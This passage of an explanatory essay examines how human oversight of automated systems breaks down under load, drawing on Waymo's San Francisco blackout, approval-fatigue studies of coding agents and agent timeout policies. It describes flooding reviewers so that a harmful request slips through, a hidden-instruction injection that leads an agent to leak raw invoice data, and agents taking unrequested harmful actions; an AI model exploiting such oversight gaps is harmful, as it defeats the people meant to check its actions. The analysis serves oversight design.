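The blackout had overloaded both the queue of cars waiting for remote assistants and the queue of dispatchers waiting for Waymo to answer their calls about those cars. As more cars waited, more of them got in the way, so calls increased just when the company was busiest. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors in March that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on the emergency line.

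For the ambulance crew, the oversight delay included much more than the time a remote assistant needed to decide. The first call to Waymo came 14 minutes after the ambulance was dispatched, and 27 minutes after that call, city staff were still asking when a field team would arrive. If the car had stalled while waiting for confirmation, a faster answer to its original request might have prevented the whole sequence, but the public records don't establish that this was why it stalled.

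The mayor got through much faster. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said he reached Waymo's executives "pretty immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. But his first texts about particular cars received only a thumbs-up, and he didn't get written confirmation that the locations were clear until 8:24 pm. Waymo's co-chief executive told him the teams had cleared them before 7 pm and had meant to let him know.

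The line has also failed without a blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes one afternoon in June 2025 without getting an effective response. A text from the mayor was needed then too. AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, requires driverless car companies to provide, by 1 July 2026, a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

### Were 70 remote assistants too few?

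Two months after the blackout, Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The total workforce must be larger, since the 70 doesn't include assistants who are off duty.

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey (2026), an assistant who has answered a request from one car returns to a "work assignment pool" and waits for the next request from any vehicle. These exchanges typically last only seconds. About half of the assistants are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines. Waymo plans staffing from records of how often cars request help in each city and at each time of day. This is sensible when requests are independent, but records of ordinary days give little indication of how many cars will need help at once in a blackout.

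By a rough calculation, the number of assistants may not have been the main problem. Suppose 70 assistants had been on duty in December and each took 30 seconds per request. They could have answered 8,400 requests an hour. If all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, the last would have waited about six minutes. Even if all 7,000 or so crossings had needed a confirmation, the team could have handled the day's requests in less than an hour of work.

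Since there was a long backlog, some part of this calculation must be wrong. Waymo matches each request only with an assistant who holds the right certification, so the number of people available may have been far below 70. Assistants also had to serve other cities. Judging a dark, crowded intersection may have taken minutes instead of seconds, and a car that got no answer may have sent its request again. Waymo keeps its requests per mile and staffing ratios confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these factors mattered most.

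The cars also made one another's problems worse. In San Francisco, a car waiting for an answer could block the cars behind it, which might then need help too, whereas the simple queue assumes that a backlog doesn't affect how fast new requests arrive. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis in photographs of the blackout were blocking others. To clear such a jam, the assistants would have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith suggested that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a shortage of people. He presented this as speculation, and Waymo's published account neither confirms nor rules it out.

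At the city's hearing in March, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout, KQED reports. Waymo's figures support him on delay. A message takes about 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with about 0.15 seconds for an assistant in the United States, and the shortest stall Waymo counted lasted two minutes.

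### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies that develop driverless vehicles how people assist the vehicles remotely. The companies were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its assistants intervene. Without that number (λ in the queueing formula), nobody outside the companies can calculate how close their assistants are to full utilisation. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't relevant to how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. That may well be true on a normal day, but at some dark signals in December the cars waited for confirmation, so the assistants' "advice" worked as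 an approval.

Markey also asked for the average and longest times a vehicle waits before a person begins to deal with its request, including time in the queue. The companies that gave figures mostly reported network delay instead, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares these delays, which averaged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and criticises the lack of a common standard. These delays matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but they are a very small part of the wait when a stationary car needs an assistant to become free.

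In its letter, Waymo put the average time for the whole process, from request to answer, at "a matter of seconds", but it gave no worst case. Even with an average of seconds over millions of miles, waits could be long on one evening in one city, as the monthly burst example shows.

The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas assistants, who hold local rather than American driving licences. All the companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, citing a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The case concerns the quality of answers more than their speed, but it shows that an assistant's mistake can matter even when the car officially makes the final decision.

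Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers work to another centre. Cutting the number of vehicles limits how many requests can arrive, though it works best if the company acts before the burst. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, replied that a truck should pull off the road safely if its request gets no answer, so slow answers shouldn't affect safety.

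Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that after the blackout, Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiment with Mitchell and now works at George Mason University, had already called for regulation of remote operations.

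### Should Waymo have stopped sooner?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's trouble during the blackout an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the company couldn't help so many robotaxis at once, though the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

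Waymo said it kept operating partly because its cars had coped with the early hours of the outage and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, also told supervisors that the company didn't immediately cancel trips and pause service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

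Concern for riders is a good reason not to abandon people mid-trip in a blacked-out city, but a weaker reason to keep accepting new bookings. Waymo could have stopped new bookings and let existing passengers finish their journeys. While requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them, every new trip through the affected area risks adding to the backlog.

How late Waymo was depends on which warning it should have acted on. Waymo says the surge came at about 5 pm, and it suspended service 55 minutes later. That is slow for a company with a round-the-clock incident team, but not extraordinary for a decision that affects a whole city. However, city records show a Waymo car blocking firefighters at 2:20 pm, and Waymo was calling cars back from about 3 pm because of power failures at its own sites. At 4 pm it was still telling the *Chronicle* that service continued. One blocked fire crew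 doesn't prove that a fleet is about to overwhelm its assistants, but with a third of the city losing power and the restoration time uncertain, there was a strong case for at least refusing new trips into the blackout area by mid-afternoon.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that letting the cars proceed without the extra confirmation could have resolved the traffic jams, according to Mass Transit. Waymo has moved partly in that direction. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In its December post, Waymo said it was adapting the checks to its current fleet size and giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

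By the end of January, Waymo had also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help people notice a surge sooner. Staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. One human judgement about the region can then replace many about individual intersections. Waymo's filing doesn't include figures on how many requests either change prevents, and fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a car's mistake.

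At the March hearing, Waymo described more training for the people who answer its emergency line, a system for prioritising problems and better staffing during major incidents. Cooper couldn't say how many extra people it had hired. Waymo also declined to tell supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when its capacity would increase, according to SFCTA. Waymo has publicly described how it intends to reduce the next burst, but not how large a burst its assistants could now handle.

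### Wuhan, where the cars were not waiting for approval

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped across the city of Wuhan. Early the next morning, traffic police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports that 100 or more vehicles were involved. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

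Baidu's cars seem to have stopped because of a fault, whereas Waymo's cars in San Francisco were working and waiting for people to answer. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the most likely explanation was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. This was an outside opinion, not an official finding. If he was right, extra remote assistants would have made little difference, because they couldn't have connected to the cars.

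Passengers still needed people to help them. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road and that customer service didn't answer his repeated calls. After about 30 minutes, he got an automated message in the car that gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

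The unanswered calls in Wuhan resemble the jammed emergency line in San Francisco, since in both cases one event gave many people a reason to call at the same time. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the support staff in Wuhan were overwhelmed or the fault had also disabled their telephone system.

A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies could no longer add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities.

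## How careful review declines under load

The queueing formulas treat service time as fixed, but a reviewer can shorten it. Suppose the reviewer who takes 40 seconds over each request, and so can answer 90 an hour, sees arrivals double from 60 an hour to 120. If she keeps to 40 seconds, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. If she cuts each review to 25 seconds, she can answer 144 an hour, and the mean time to an answer rises only from 2 minutes to 2.5, even though the workload has doubled.

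When reviewers are short of time, the easiest step to skip is understanding what they are approving. The engineer in the database example spent three minutes finding out what the table contained, but the approval log would have looked the same if she hadn't.

Automation bias and approval fatigue both tend to make reviewers less careful. Automation bias is trusting the agent too much, and approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. The two can look the same to an observer, but a break should help a tired reviewer more than an overly trusting one.

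### When agents decide faster than people can check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, use two rates to describe the problem. *G* is the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval, and *H* is the rate at which a person can verify them. To verify a decision, the reviewer must understand what the change does and how it could fail, not just see that the automated tests passed.

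When *G* is at most *H*, reviewers can understand what they approve. As *G* rises above *H*, they have less time for each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review changes in kind once *G* exceeds *τH*, where *τ* is a threshold that depends on the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the tools. Beyond that point, reviewers don't have time to understand the decisions, so they approve them based on substitutes such as passed tests, which the paper calls ritual review. The "responsibility vacuum" in its title is a decision that goes ahead even though nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

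They also argue that adding automated checks can make this worse. A test result takes a second to read and the code takes much longer, so a reviewer short of time reads more results and less code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, offers some support for this. It found developers using test results as guarantees that code was correct.

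Romanchuk and Bondar argue for their model without presenting data, and say that their claim doesn't require anyone to measure *τ*. Part of the argument is close to arithmetic, since a person who can properly check 90 requests an hour can't properly check 120. The sudden switch at *τ* is less convincing. It depends on reviewers spreading their time evenly, but a reviewer facing four times as many requests as she can check could examine a quarter of them properly and leave the rest waiting. Romanchuk and Bondar largely exclude this by assuming that the organisation values throughput over careful checking. That assumption is often realistic, but it means that the collapse of careful review is partly a management choice.

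They see three solutions: limit how many decisions agents generate, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions instead of single ones, or openly accept that the system acts by itself and hold the organisation liable.

### Anthropic's test with one dangerous prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a planted-hazard test, which slips a known dangerous request among routine ones to see whether the reviewer refuses it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

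The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the two cases of disagreement, and the remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
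| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer, the testers would have stopped only six that the reviewer let through. Another 110 would have passed both.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when that prompt appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

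The testers' poor early performance may matter more than its later decline. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command before a long session could have worn them down. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Shorter sessions alone wouldn't fix any of these problems.

When reviewers catch so few harmful actions, asking for review may cost more than it saves. With the costs in the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions saves an average of $6.80 per request, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about two minutes. At 5 per cent, the saving is $2.50, which is less than the $5 cost of the review.

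### How far to trust these numbers

Anthropic was justifying its upcoming move to make its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval was worse. The test also took place in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy anyone's own work. People guarding their own production database would probably refuse more often than 13.6 per cent of the time, although the study can't show how much more.

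In the same announcement, Anthropic also reports that 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions under the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker than the first because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and because an AI model graded the harm.

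These percentages therefore depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged as well as how many harmful ones. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 10 in each mode. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones in total, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for automated, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

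In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the automated reviewer let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Independent experiments have since found that people refuse more often, though these experiments weren't replications. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When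 a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional short prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests.

Participants in both experiments met a bad request every two or three prompts, which gave them a reason to keep reading. They also answered far fewer prompts than the testers in Anthropic's longer sessions. Yan's prompts were in plain language, and people might have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. For example, 88 per cent of those approving by hand let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The 13.6 per cent figure probably applies best to technical prompts that are nearly all harmless, as in most coding work.

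### Evidence from everyday work

Evidence from real projects suggests that review becomes less careful over time, but this evidence is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' proposed changes to open-source software, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

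Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing confidence in good code. They note that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved. Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments.

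The median time from a proposal's arrival to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so even if people were reviewing less carefully, that didn't keep the queue short.

Developers who read agents' code carefully may still approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43 per cent among those who didn't. That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve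 more casually. All of these figures rely on developers' reports of their own habits.

### Commands approved, plans rejected

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93 per cent in March 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

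Many users have stopped answering the prompts at all. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers almost all of those rules broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine whatever code the script contains.

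Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. This suggests that companies should ask people less often, about larger decisions. A plan comes before the work starts, when it is easy to change, and describes what the agent is trying to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plan approvals give users some of the richest information, whereas most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

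The contrast doesn't prove that people catch more dangers in plans. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous plans to test whether people noticed them. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

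Their experiment tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

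Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

The fullest presentation more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled decision time. A company that adopted it without reducing the number of requests would double its reviewers' workload and soon put them under pressure to skim again.

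Asking for approval less often didn't help by itself in Yan's experiment. People who saw only the 10 actions an AI model had selected approved 46 per cent of the unrequested ones, while those who saw all 18 approved 40 per cent. An 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter. For now, there is better evidence for explaining approval requests well than for making fewer of them.

### How more requests can make a system less safe

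Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns approval fatigue into a formula. A guard program scores the risk of each action and either lets it run or escalates it, which means sending it to a reviewer. After ℓ escalations, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request is

*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before fatigue begins. If *C* is 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request, 60 per cent of dangers at the 45th, and only 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

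A dangerous action can get through if the guard doesn't escalate it or if a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely. While the reviewer is tiring, each extra request lowers her chance of catching a later dangerous one by two percentage points. If 20 dangerous requests are still to come in that period, one extra harmless request makes her miss 0.4 more of them on average.

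Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions and varied the share that the guard escalated.

| Requests before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human subjects took part. Turan labelled the actions, an AI model scored the less obvious ones, and the formula simulated a reviewer getting tired. Three AI personas judged the same actions to test how much reviewers might disagree about risk, and they agreed only moderately. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and that a human study is still needed.

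The percentages shouldn't be applied to real systems, because two thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, whereas most real requests are harmless. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent even early on. The useful part is the reasoning about reviewers' attention. A harmless request uses attention that a later dangerous one may need, so escalating every request as a precaution can make oversight worse. Someone who wanted a harmful action approved could also exploit this by flooding reviewers with harmless requests.

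### What long use does to reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents wears down the people who oversee them. Users have to do their own work while judging whether each step the agent takes is safe. Agents present their plans and reasoning in a way that follows their own processing rather than what users need to know. Users then fall back on quick judgements, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.

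Mitchell and colleagues also expect reviewers to lose skill, because people who hand work to an agent get less practice at it and so become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of good work, approvals from tired reviewers count too. Training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, without anyone intending it, and this would make careful review even less likely.

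Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's success in learning to judge search results doesn't show that they will adapt to overseeing agents, because a search engine gives them results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. They agree that better tools are necessary but don't expect better explanations to solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and reading it takes the same attention that reviewers are already running out of. They therefore also want organisations to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

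The position paper draws on other people's research, including studies of older automation and of people writing with chatbots. It doesn't track the skill of people who approve agents' actions, and it presents the training loop only as a possibility. Anthropic's test covered single sessions, and Yu and colleagues measured approvals and comments over months but not whether reviewers were right. If Mitchell and colleagues are correct about lost skill, shorter queues and rest would restore reviewers' attention but not the knowledge they need to recognise a bad request.

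## What an agent does while it waits

When nobody answers an agent's request, a rule determines what the agent does next, and the harm from the delay depends on that rule. In the earlier burst, 300 agents send requests at noon and one reviewer answers 90 an hour. If each request expires after 30 minutes, she answers 45 by 12:30 and the other 255 expire. Depending on the rule, those 255 agents then either act unchecked or abandon their tasks.

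Designers can have a waiting agent hold until somebody answers, proceed or refuse after a time limit, move to a safe state, or pass the request to another reviewer.

### Holding, and a migration stopped halfway

An agent that holds does nothing that a reviewer hasn't approved, but the risk of holding depends on where the agent stops. An agent that has drafted a report can safely wait all weekend. Holding is much riskier when the agent has stopped partway through something, as the robotaxis did at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out.

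Suppose an agent at an online shop is reorganising the table that stores orders. It opens a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. Within it, the agent adds a column for delivery addresses, copies the addresses across, and asks for approval to delete the old column. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, adding a column locks the table until the transaction ends, so nobody can read or write an order while the agent waits.

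If the shop takes 200 orders a minute and its website has 100 connections to the database, orders waiting for the lock use up every connection in 30 seconds. Pages unrelated to orders then fail too. If the reviewer looks in the table to see what the old column contains, her query also waits for the lock, which the agent will release only after she answers.

The agent could avoid this by asking before it opens the transaction, but a migration that holds no lock can still go wrong during a pause. Suppose the agent copies addresses in small batches and stops after 22 million of 40 million. Customers keep changing their addresses in the old column, so three hours later some of the copies are out of date. If the agent finished the job without checking them, the shop would send parcels to the wrong homes.

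When hundreds of agents wait for approval at once, the stoppage spreads to agents that need their results but have not requested approval themselves. If two other agents depend on each waiting agent, a burst of 300 requests stops 900 agents. As the reviewer works through the queue, the agents she releases request their next approvals, which adds to the backlog.

### Proceeding or refusing after a time limit

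An agent that proceeds when the time limit expires never stalls for long. This policy makes sense when a delay would usually do more damage than a mistake. In the burst, however, 255 actions run unchecked just after something unusual has happened to all the agents. If a faulty update caused their requests, they may all be about to make the same mistake. An attacker who flooded the queue would only have to wait half an hour for a harmful request to run without review.

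Refusing a request after the time limit prevents unchecked actions, but the refusal is harmless only if the action could wait. If an agent needs permission to close a security hole or restart a failing server, a refusal lets the damage continue. Refusing one command also doesn't undo the earlier ones, so in the shop, the table stays locked until somebody ends the transaction.

Agents may also respond to a refusal by asking again. If all 255 do so at 12:30, the reviewer has as much work as before, but no request in her queue is ever more than 30 minutes old, even though some tasks have been waiting since noon. A company that tracks the age of its queue, as Reid and colleagues advise, should therefore measure each task's wait from its first request.

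### Safe states and second reviewers

A safe state is a condition an agent can enter and hold without human help and without causing harm. Aurora's trucks are meant to reach one by pulling off the road. The shop's agent can reach one by undoing its transaction, which unlocks the table and leaves it as it was. While an agent is in a safe state, it takes no unapproved action, the traffic or transactions around it can continue, and the reviewer has time to think.

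Designers have to plan a safe state for every point where an agent might stop, but some points don't have one. An agent that has emailed new prices to half of a shop's customers can't take the emails back. A safe state that works for one agent may fail for hundreds. A roadside may have room for one truck but not for 300, and 300 agents that undo large changes at once can overload the database server they share. Restarting the agents may then require another 300 approvals.

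Passing the request to another reviewer works well when the usual one is ill or asleep. It does little for a burst if each reviewer gets the requests only after the previous reviewer's time limit runs out. With a 30-minute limit, each person answers 45 before the rest pass to the next reviewer, so the 300 requests go through seven people. Only one person works on the burst at a time, so the last answer still comes after 3 hours and 20 minutes. If all seven had shared the requests from noon, they would have finished in under half an hour.

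### What products and cloud guidance prescribe

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approvals with no time limit or fallback among common mistakes, because agents can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends that expired requests go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, and that companies monitor the length of the queue. Companies must decide for themselves what the safe default is, which is the hard part in a case like the migration.

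Documentation from the cloud company Cloudflare gives an example of a workflow that waits seven days for a response, then escalates or rejects the request. Developers can also set a limit of an hour or 30 minutes. A week might suit an expense claim, but an agent that has locked a database table could block other processes from using it for that whole time.

Claude Code mostly denies actions when it can't get a decision on them, according to Anthropic's documentation. In a run with no user present, it denies actions that need approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve them. A setting called dontAsk denies anything that would otherwise prompt the user, so the session never waits. Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's servers return no verdict from the automated reviewer, for example because the check timed out. A fault in that service could therefore block many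 agents at once, but it wouldn't let them act unchecked.

By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks changes to production databases, such as the shop's migration. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a common cause made many agents attempt blocked actions, their users could all start getting prompts within minutes.

Some settings in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, could turn an expired approval request into permission, according to its design note *Multi-surface operator approvals*. By default, the software refused when it couldn't reach a reviewer, but its documentation also describes a setting that lets through commands from an approved list.

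The design note proposes that a request count as refused if it times out, its task is cancelled, the software restarts or there is no way to reach a reviewer. If several reviewers answered the same request, the first answer would stand. A restart would cancel every waiting request, because the software keeps the details needed to run the commands only in memory. That is safer than running a command on an old approval, but one restart could make hundreds of agents fail together. The note's planned tests include two people answering at once, but not hundreds of requests expiring at the same time.

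OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send eligible requests to an automated reviewer from the start, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's documentation also describes a setting under which Codex never stops to ask.

### How long is a review worth waiting for?

A simple rule compares the harm a review prevents with the cost of waiting for it. Waiting is better than proceeding unchecked when

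*p D q > c W*

where *p* is the chance of harm, *D* the damage, *q* the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, *c* the cost of a minute's wait, and *W* the wait in minutes.

Suppose an action has a one in a thousand chance of doing $1 million of damage, and waiting costs $20 a minute. The dollar figures are invented. A reviewer who catches half of harmful actions prevents $500 of damage per request on average, so her answer is worth waiting for if it comes within 25 minutes. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the limit is 6.8 minutes. In the burst of 300, waiting would then be better than proceeding for only the first 37 requests at the higher catch rate, and the first 10 at the lower.

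Because *W* is the time still to wait, a fixed limit on time already waited works poorly when the reviewer is busy. At noon, the 40th agent in the queue faces a wait of nearly 27 minutes, just over the better reviewer's limit. By 12:20 it has less than seven minutes left, so it should clearly stay. A time limit removes the requests that have waited longest, which in an orderly queue are the ones about to get an answer. It makes more sense when the reviewer is absent, because a long wait then suggests that no answer is coming. Software that tracks an agent's place in the queue can distinguish the two situations.

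The rule also leaves out the option of dropping the action. Running the action unchecked costs $1,000 in expected damage, so if the action is worth only $800, the agent should never run it without review, however long the queue. The better reviewer would still miss $500 of that damage, which leaves $300 to cover the cost of waiting for her. That is enough for 15 minutes, after which the agent should drop the action. With the weaker reviewer, the agent should drop it at once, because she would miss $864 of the damage, more than the action is worth.

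Wrongful refusals also reduce the value of a review. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short prompt refused about 8 per cent of harmless requests. If each wrongful refusal loses an action worth $1,500, the average loss is $120 per request. This loss lowers the better reviewer's limit from 25 minutes to 19, and the weaker one's from 6.8 minutes to less than one.

Two risks with the same expected loss can have very different worst cases. If the 255 expired requests in the burst go ahead and their risks are independent, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one does $1 million of damage. If they all depend on the same fault, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they all go wrong and do $255 million of damage. The expected loss is $255,000 in both cases, but only the second could destroy the company. A company should require approval for any action that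 could cause a loss it couldn't survive or reverse, however long the wait, and make sure that its agents can wait safely.

The harm from waiting is rarely the same every minute. In the shop, the lock does almost no harm in the first few seconds, but after half a minute the whole website is failing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In air defence, a slow decision can let an enemy missile through. The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, therefore has two modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

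During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these were two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, and that the other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles.

An RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and they launched a missile that killed both airmen.

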